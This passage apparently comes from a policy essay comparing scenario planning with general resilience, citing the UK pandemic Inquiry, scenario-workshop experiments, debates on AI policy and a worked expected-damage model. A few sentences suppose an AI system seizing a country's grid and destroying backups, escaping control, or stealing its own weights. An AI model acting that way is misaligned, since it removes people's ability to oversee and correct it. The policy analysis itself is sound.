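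Witnesses at the Inquiry drew different conclusions. Christopher Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, thought the department had been "overreliant on plans, period" and wanted flexible capabilities. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, also preferred capabilities that would help in many emergencies. Hallett wanted such capabilities too, but thought officials should work through a range of scenarios for each risk and give less weight to likelihood. Katharine Hammond, former head of the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, objected that the unit had too few staff to plan for several pandemics.

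Each proposal depends on the other. Planners who had listed general capabilities from the influenza scenario would probably have left out mass contact tracing, because the scenario assumed that tracing would fail. They would have included it if they had also used a scenario about a virus that tracing could slow. However, the Inquiry cannot show how many deaths better planning would have prevented, and two of its expert witnesses thought it unreasonable to expect full readiness for an unknown disease on this scale.

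The UK government (2025) reported in July on how it was carrying out the Inquiry's recommendations. It planned to review how its national risk assessment uses additional scenarios, and was working with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that starts from the country's capabilities and examines how they would fare in a wider range of scenarios. It intended to hold a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, but warned that reports on these exercises could take up to 12 months to appear, although Hallett had asked for them within three. If the AI capabilities in an exercise kept doubling every four months, they would double three times during a 12-month wait for the report.

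### Do scenarios improve decisions?

An experiment can separate the effect of scenarios from the effects of money, leadership and luck, but few researchers have tried one with experienced decision-makers. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes workshops at three American transport agencies. Invited experts, including company executives and government planners, judged possible investments in roads, ports and railways over the next 30 years.

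The experts gave their opinions before seeing any scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. The experts spent the morning discussing their scenario in groups and voting on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. After lunch they compared results across scenarios and looked for investments that were useful in most of them and wasteful in none. This is a simple form of robust decision making that uses poker chips instead of a computer model.

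At two of the agencies, the experts changed 55% and 69% of their judgements between an online survey a few days before the workshop and the end of the workshop. Their average confidence hardly changed. At the agency where the researchers measured confidence most precisely, it was 81% both before and after. One earlier experiment with students had found that scenarios lowered confidence, and another had found that they raised it.

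A single scenario shifted experts' opinions towards the investments that suited it. When experts at the second agency changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% of all changes. Part of this difference was almost inevitable, because the same experts had voted on which investments were useful. Still, a government that shows ministers a single vivid scenario should expect some of them to come away favouring the investments that suit it. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand were about half as likely as the others to change their minds.

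At the third agency, the experts chose either to commit money to specific projects or to take more flexible options. The share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. That shift would be valuable to an AI planner who may have to move money quickly, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 27 people made the 351 choices, so there were far fewer than 351 independent opinions. The questionnaire identified the flexible options, and there was no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Phadnis and colleagues also did not test whether the new choices were better.

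Other studies leave much the same gap. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 management students in which scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Students who used scenarios also rated their own decisions as better than students who used traditional planning tools did, but people are poor judges of their own decisions. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) reports a study of four companies in which participants moved towards more intuitive decision-making, which could be good or bad.

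*Overcoming strategic persistence* provides evidence closer to what governments need. It describes a laboratory simulation in which players had to abandon their strategy to succeed. Considering several scenarios helped them do so, partly by making them believe in a new strategy, but the effect depended on how well they had been doing before. A government whose four-year programme has just become obsolete needs the same ability to change course, but its officials may also have to cancel contracts and disappoint colleagues, which the players did not.

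These studies give moderate evidence that scenarios change people's minds and weak evidence that the changes are improvements. None of them followed a government through a real crisis. Experiments have not tested general resilience any better, and much of the case for it comes from past disasters, where it is easy to see in hindsight which spare capacity would have helped.

### Three positions on AI

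In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience should be at the centre of AI policy and call it "the most neglected component today". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, which limits what anyone can achieve by restricting access or making individual models safer. They propose a broad range of defences, including reformed institutions, with safer models as only one part.

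Their confidence that society will have time to adapt comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. The essay argues that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how quickly AI transforms society. A company may discover a drug in a week, for example, but clinical trials still take years.

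This argument is less reassuring about attacks than about the economy, because slow institutions delay defences as well as benefits. A criminal gang can start using a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may need months to approve a security change. Although Kapoor and colleagues object to treating slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe, they make some use of anticipation themselves. They want early warning of sudden progress and are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

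Others think that some AI threats leave no room for recovery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that people usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, which is impossible when an error ends civilisation. If an AI system took permanent control of a country's power grid, factories and communications, backups would be of little use because the system could destroy them or stop anyone from restoring them.

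One reply is that prevention requires knowledge nobody has. If researchers cannot say how a system would escape control, a ministry may spend billions on stopping it in the wrong place. But some preventive measures do not depend on a detailed scenario. Better security around a model's weights would make theft harder for a spy, a criminal or the model itself. Requiring developers to test a model before using it internally would apply to dangers that no scenario describes.

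The argument from irreversibility also needs a limit, because people can imagine a route to catastrophe from almost any powerful technology. A government that acted on every such route would spend its whole budget on prevention, and some of its measures would create new dangers. For example, giving one agency control of all advanced AI might prevent an accident but make a dictatorship easier. Supporters of prevention therefore have to show that the threat is plausible, that the damage would be permanent, and that their measure would reduce the threat.

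People who see scenarios as a way to choose resilience measures reject the idea that a government must pick one or the other. The British scenarios for 2030, robust decision making and the Royal Academy's pilot all take this approach. Their case is persuasive because even "general" protection requires specific choices. A country has to decide whether to store water, train nurses or buy spare transformers, and it cannot choose sensibly without some idea of what might go wrong. The danger is that a team spends a year on its scenarios and has no money or time left for the resilience measures.

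### How sure do planners have to be?

An example with invented figures shows what the choice between targeted preparation and resilience depends on. Suppose a country will face one serious AI-related shock and can fund only one of the two, which cost the same. With neither, the shock does 100 units of damage. Targeted preparation cuts the damage to 10 if the shock is the one foreseen, but does nothing against any other. Resilience cuts the damage from any shock to 50.

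Let *p* be the probability that the shock is the one officials foresaw. With targeted preparation, the expected damage is 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 90*p*. This is lower than 50 only if *p* is above 0.56. Officials who consider the foreseen threat the most likely one, but give it a probability of only 0.4, should choose resilience.

If AI capabilities jump ahead and the targeted measures are late 30% of the time, the foreseen threat does its full damage in those cases, and its average damage rises from 10 to 37. Targeting then does better than resilience only if *p* is above 0.79. If resilience is late equally often, the average damage under resilience rises from 50 to 65 and the threshold returns to 0.56.

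| What is late 30% of the time | Expected damage with targeting | Expected damage with resilience | Targeting wins if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 − 90*p* | 50 | 0.56 |
| Targeted measures only | 100 − 63*p* | 50 | 0.79 |
| Both | 100 − 63*p* | 65 | 0.56 |
| Resilience only | 100 − 90*p* | 65 | 0.39 |

A jump in capability therefore favours whichever measures are ready sooner. It favours resilience only if that resilience already exists. Project Glasswing, a targeted measure, began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whereas replacing the control systems of hundreds of water companies would protect against many threats but take years. But if targeted measures would be late more than 44% of the time and resilience would be on time, resilience is the better choice even when officials know exactly which threat is coming.

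The table of past outbreaks in Hallett's report on Britain's pandemic planning includes seven that spread around the world between 1889 and 2019, and five of them were certainly influenza. That gives a *p* of 0.71, although seven is a small sample. With the damage figures used here, a ministry that could make only one kind of preparation would have been right to choose influenza, provided it finished the work. If it would be late 30% of the time, that would have been the wrong choice, and in June 2020 Britain had finished acting on fewer than half of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus.

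The value of *p* also depends on how broadly officials define the foreseen threat. "An AI-aided cyberattack" is much more likely than "an AI agent attacking the water supply of naval ports", but a single measure will rarely cut the damage from every AI-aided cyberattack to 10. Planners who combine the high probability of the broad threat with the high effectiveness of a narrow measure are using figures for two different threats.

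Influenza viruses evolve, but criminals can also study the national plan and change *p* after the money is spent, for instance by switching from well-protected banks to exposed hospitals. A *p* of 0.7 on the day of the decision might be 0.4 by the time the defences are ready, which would make resilience the better choice.

### Irreversible harm and mixed budgets

The calculation treats all damage as recoverable. Suppose the foreseen threat would instead do 1,000 units of damage, because much of it would be permanent, and that resilience does nothing against it. Targeted preparation reduces the damage to 100. Other threats still do 100, or 50 with resilience. Targeted preparation is now the better choice if *p* is above about 0.05, which supports people who want to prevent loss of control even though they think it unlikely.

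The result depends heavily on whether the prevention works. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of cutting the damage to 100 and otherwise did nothing, *p* would have to be above 0.36. Research into whether a safety measure works can therefore matter as much as a better estimate of the danger. The calculation also stops being useful if someone treats the loss as infinite, because even the slightest chance of preventing it would then justify any amount of effort.

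The original example also omits a benefit of resilience, which often helps in emergencies unrelated to AI. If spare capacity also prevented 10 units of damage from floods and ordinary computer failures, the threshold would rise from 0.56 to 0.67.

The calculation also assumes that officials spend everything on one approach, but most governments divide their money. If half the money bought exactly half the protection, a mixture would never have lower expected damage than the better single approach. But the first purchases often add the most protection. Suppose half the budget buys 70% of the protection that the whole budget would. The half spent on the foreseen threat removes 63% of the damage from that threat, and the half spent on resilience removes 35% of whatever damage remains. The foreseen shock then causes damage of about 24, and any other shock causes damage of 65.

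This mixture has the lowest expected cost whenever *p* is between 0.37 and 0.71, a range that covers many real disagreements between experts. Its largest regret, Lempert's measure, is 15, compared with 40 for resilience alone and 50 for targeting alone, so officials who cannot agree on *p* may still agree on the mixture. Its advantage disappears for projects that are useless until they are complete, such as a vaccine factory, where half the money may buy a building that cannot make any vaccine.
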